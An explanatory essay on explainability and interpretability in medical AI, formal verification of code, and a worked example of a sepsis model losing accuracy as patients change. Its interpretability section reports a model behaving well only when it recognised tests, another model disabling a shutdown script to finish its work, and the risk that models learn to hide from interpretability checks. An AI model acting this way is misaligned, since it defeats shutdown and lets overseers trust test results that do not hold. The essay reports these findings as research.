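Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, object to the available explanation methods. A heat map may show that a model relied on one part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess whether the model detected pneumonia there or an irrelevant detail. They prefer thorough validation, where developers built the model and at other hospitals, and caution against making explainability a requirement. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* points out that many of the AI devices the FDA has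 allowed on the market are black boxes. A rule requiring explanations would therefore mean adding after-the-fact explanations to them. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in such an explanation for a cause.

Objections to existing methods are good reasons not to require them, but they could equally justify research into better ones. London's argument is harder to answer with research, because it would apply even if every explanation were faithful.

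*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. This counts against the claim that collaboration raises the need for explanation. A clinician who works with the system can at least compare its advice with other evidence, while an autonomous system may act before anyone has made that comparison.

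### Complete understanding or useful tools?

Researchers who study networks from the inside also disagree about what to aim for. In December 2025 Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It could not rule out eventual success, but the goal still seemed far out of reach. The team now chooses a specific safety problem, finds a task on current models that measures progress, and tries the simplest methods first.

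The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour, in which the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had at least partly corrected a false result from ordinary tests without anything close to a full account of the network.

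In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read its chain of thought and suspected that it had received conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's signals into features people can read. It had expected detectors built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The researchers had been measuring how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's signals, which was a poor measure of how useful the features would be. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging all interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible.

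In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), who works at OpenAI but was writing personally, defends the larger goal of full understanding. Gao compares it to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from its output. Such knowledge might also apply to future systems very different from today's. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although it had to train new, sparser models. Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

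One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermined the answer. Another reader worried that, under the modest approach, developers who train a model to pass an interpretability check may teach it to hide what the check looks for.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant to interpret a model by predicting its behaviour from its internal signals. The assistant has to pass the information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. This could work for much larger models, and people could test the predictions, but they would still need to check that the concepts' labels were right.

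Interpretability research has already helped engineers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes how researchers in 2013 used a new attribution method to find a leading image classifier. But most of the paper's examples are improvements to models, and a better model does not necessarily give its users better explanations.

### What each route can establish

| Route | What it can establish | Where it fails |
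|---|---|---|
| Testing on outcomes | How often a system is right, and whether people do better with it | Conditions change, failures are rare, or the system behaves differently in tests |
| Formal verification | That a program has a stated property for every permitted input | Nobody can state the goal exactly, or real conditions differ from the assumed ones |
| A model simple enough to read | How each input affects the result | The task needs a large network, or nobody notices a bad rule |
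| Explanation of a complex model | A possible cause of an output, which people can then test | The account is unfaithful, or people misread it |

Formal verification has become much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many programs share. Developers usually check such libraries with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. No fuzz test could try every input of up to 64 megabytes, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

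Claude's proofs cover all of them. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs show the programs behind 239 fuzz tests will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found along the way. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the proof code at a billion lines, which the proof checker Rocq verified.

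The guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux with a fixed amount of memory, and it does not rule out other kinds of bug. Google DeepMind has since verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal as compiled for Arm chips, the kind in most phones. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the AI agents marked 1% of the code for people to review.

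A proof also needs an exact statement of what the program should do, which Bun lacked. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program. "Never crash" is easy to state exactly, but "Warn us when a patient is developing sepsis" is not, because nobody can define sepsis completely in terms of the numbers the software receives. An engineer might prove that higher lactate never lowers the risk score, but the score could still be wrong. Verification is therefore more promising for the code that AI writes than for the judgements it makes about patients.

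### When the patients change

Imagine a sepsis model that relies heavily on a fast pulse and takes no account of medicines. Beta-blockers, a common type of heart drug, slow the pulse, so a patient taking them may develop sepsis without a racing heart. Suppose the model catches 40% of sepsis cases in these patients and 82% in everyone else. If they make up 5% of sepsis cases, the model catches

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 82% ≈ 80%

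The hospital then opens a heart centre, and their share rises to 30%. The model now catches

0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 82% ≈ 69%

The original test was accurate, but for a different mix of patients. With about 60 sepsis cases a month, a fortnightly check would cover 28 of them, and the model would catch about 19 instead of 22. At the old rate, chance alone would produce a result that low about 9% of the time, so the engineers might well ignore it. After three months they would almost certainly notice the fall, though they couldn't tell its cause from the figures, and by then the model would have missed about 19 more cases than it would have at the old rate.

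The "top reasons" on an alert would not help either, because a missed patient has no alert. The engineers need an explanation of the whole model. If it showed how much the model depended on pulse, a heart specialist could see the danger before the centre opened. The hospital could then check its past records. Among 1,000 sepsis cases, it would find 50 patients on beta-blockers, and the model would have caught only 20 of those 50.

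The engineers could have found this by testing alone if they had thought to test that group. But there are hundreds of possible groups, and an explanation gives them a reason to try that one. With a model simple enough to read, they could see the same dependence in its curve for pulse, without a separate explanation method.

The explanation itself could be wrong. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that hospitals often turn to explanations to restore confidence when data or patients change, although the methods can be unstable and only loosely faithful to the model. The check against past records would make this explanation safe to act on.

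### Which part is short of money?

A funder who gives priority to explainability could pay for methods that describe a model faithfully, for explanations that nurses or loan officers can use, or for trials that measure whether those explanations improve their decisions. *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* argues that research on networks' internals has concentrated on faithfulness and paid too little attention to the person who receives the explanation.

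The available budgets do not show which of the three is most underfunded. The federation gives no spending figures, and the $40 million for AI Forge and the totals for the British and Chinese programmes are not broken down among the three. All three programmes pay for new methods without requiring user trials, and AI companies also employ their own researchers to study models' internals. Trials with users therefore look the most neglected, although faithful methods for large models are still far from finished and may need more money in total.

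A basic trial need not cost much. Suppose nurses set aside 40% of false alerts with the current display, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 45%. A common rule of thumb for the number of judgements needed with each display is

16 · p(1 − p) / δ² = 16 × 0.425 × 0.575 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

where *p* is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. A nurse who judged 40 past cases would see about 32 false alerts, so the trial would need about 50 nurses for each display, and somewhat more because one nurse's judgements tend to be alike. Paying 100 nurses for an afternoon would use a small part of a UKRI grant of up to £482,000. Preparing realistic cases and persuading hospitals to release the staff would probably be harder than finding the money, and a team of computer scientists has little reason to take on either unless the funder requires it.
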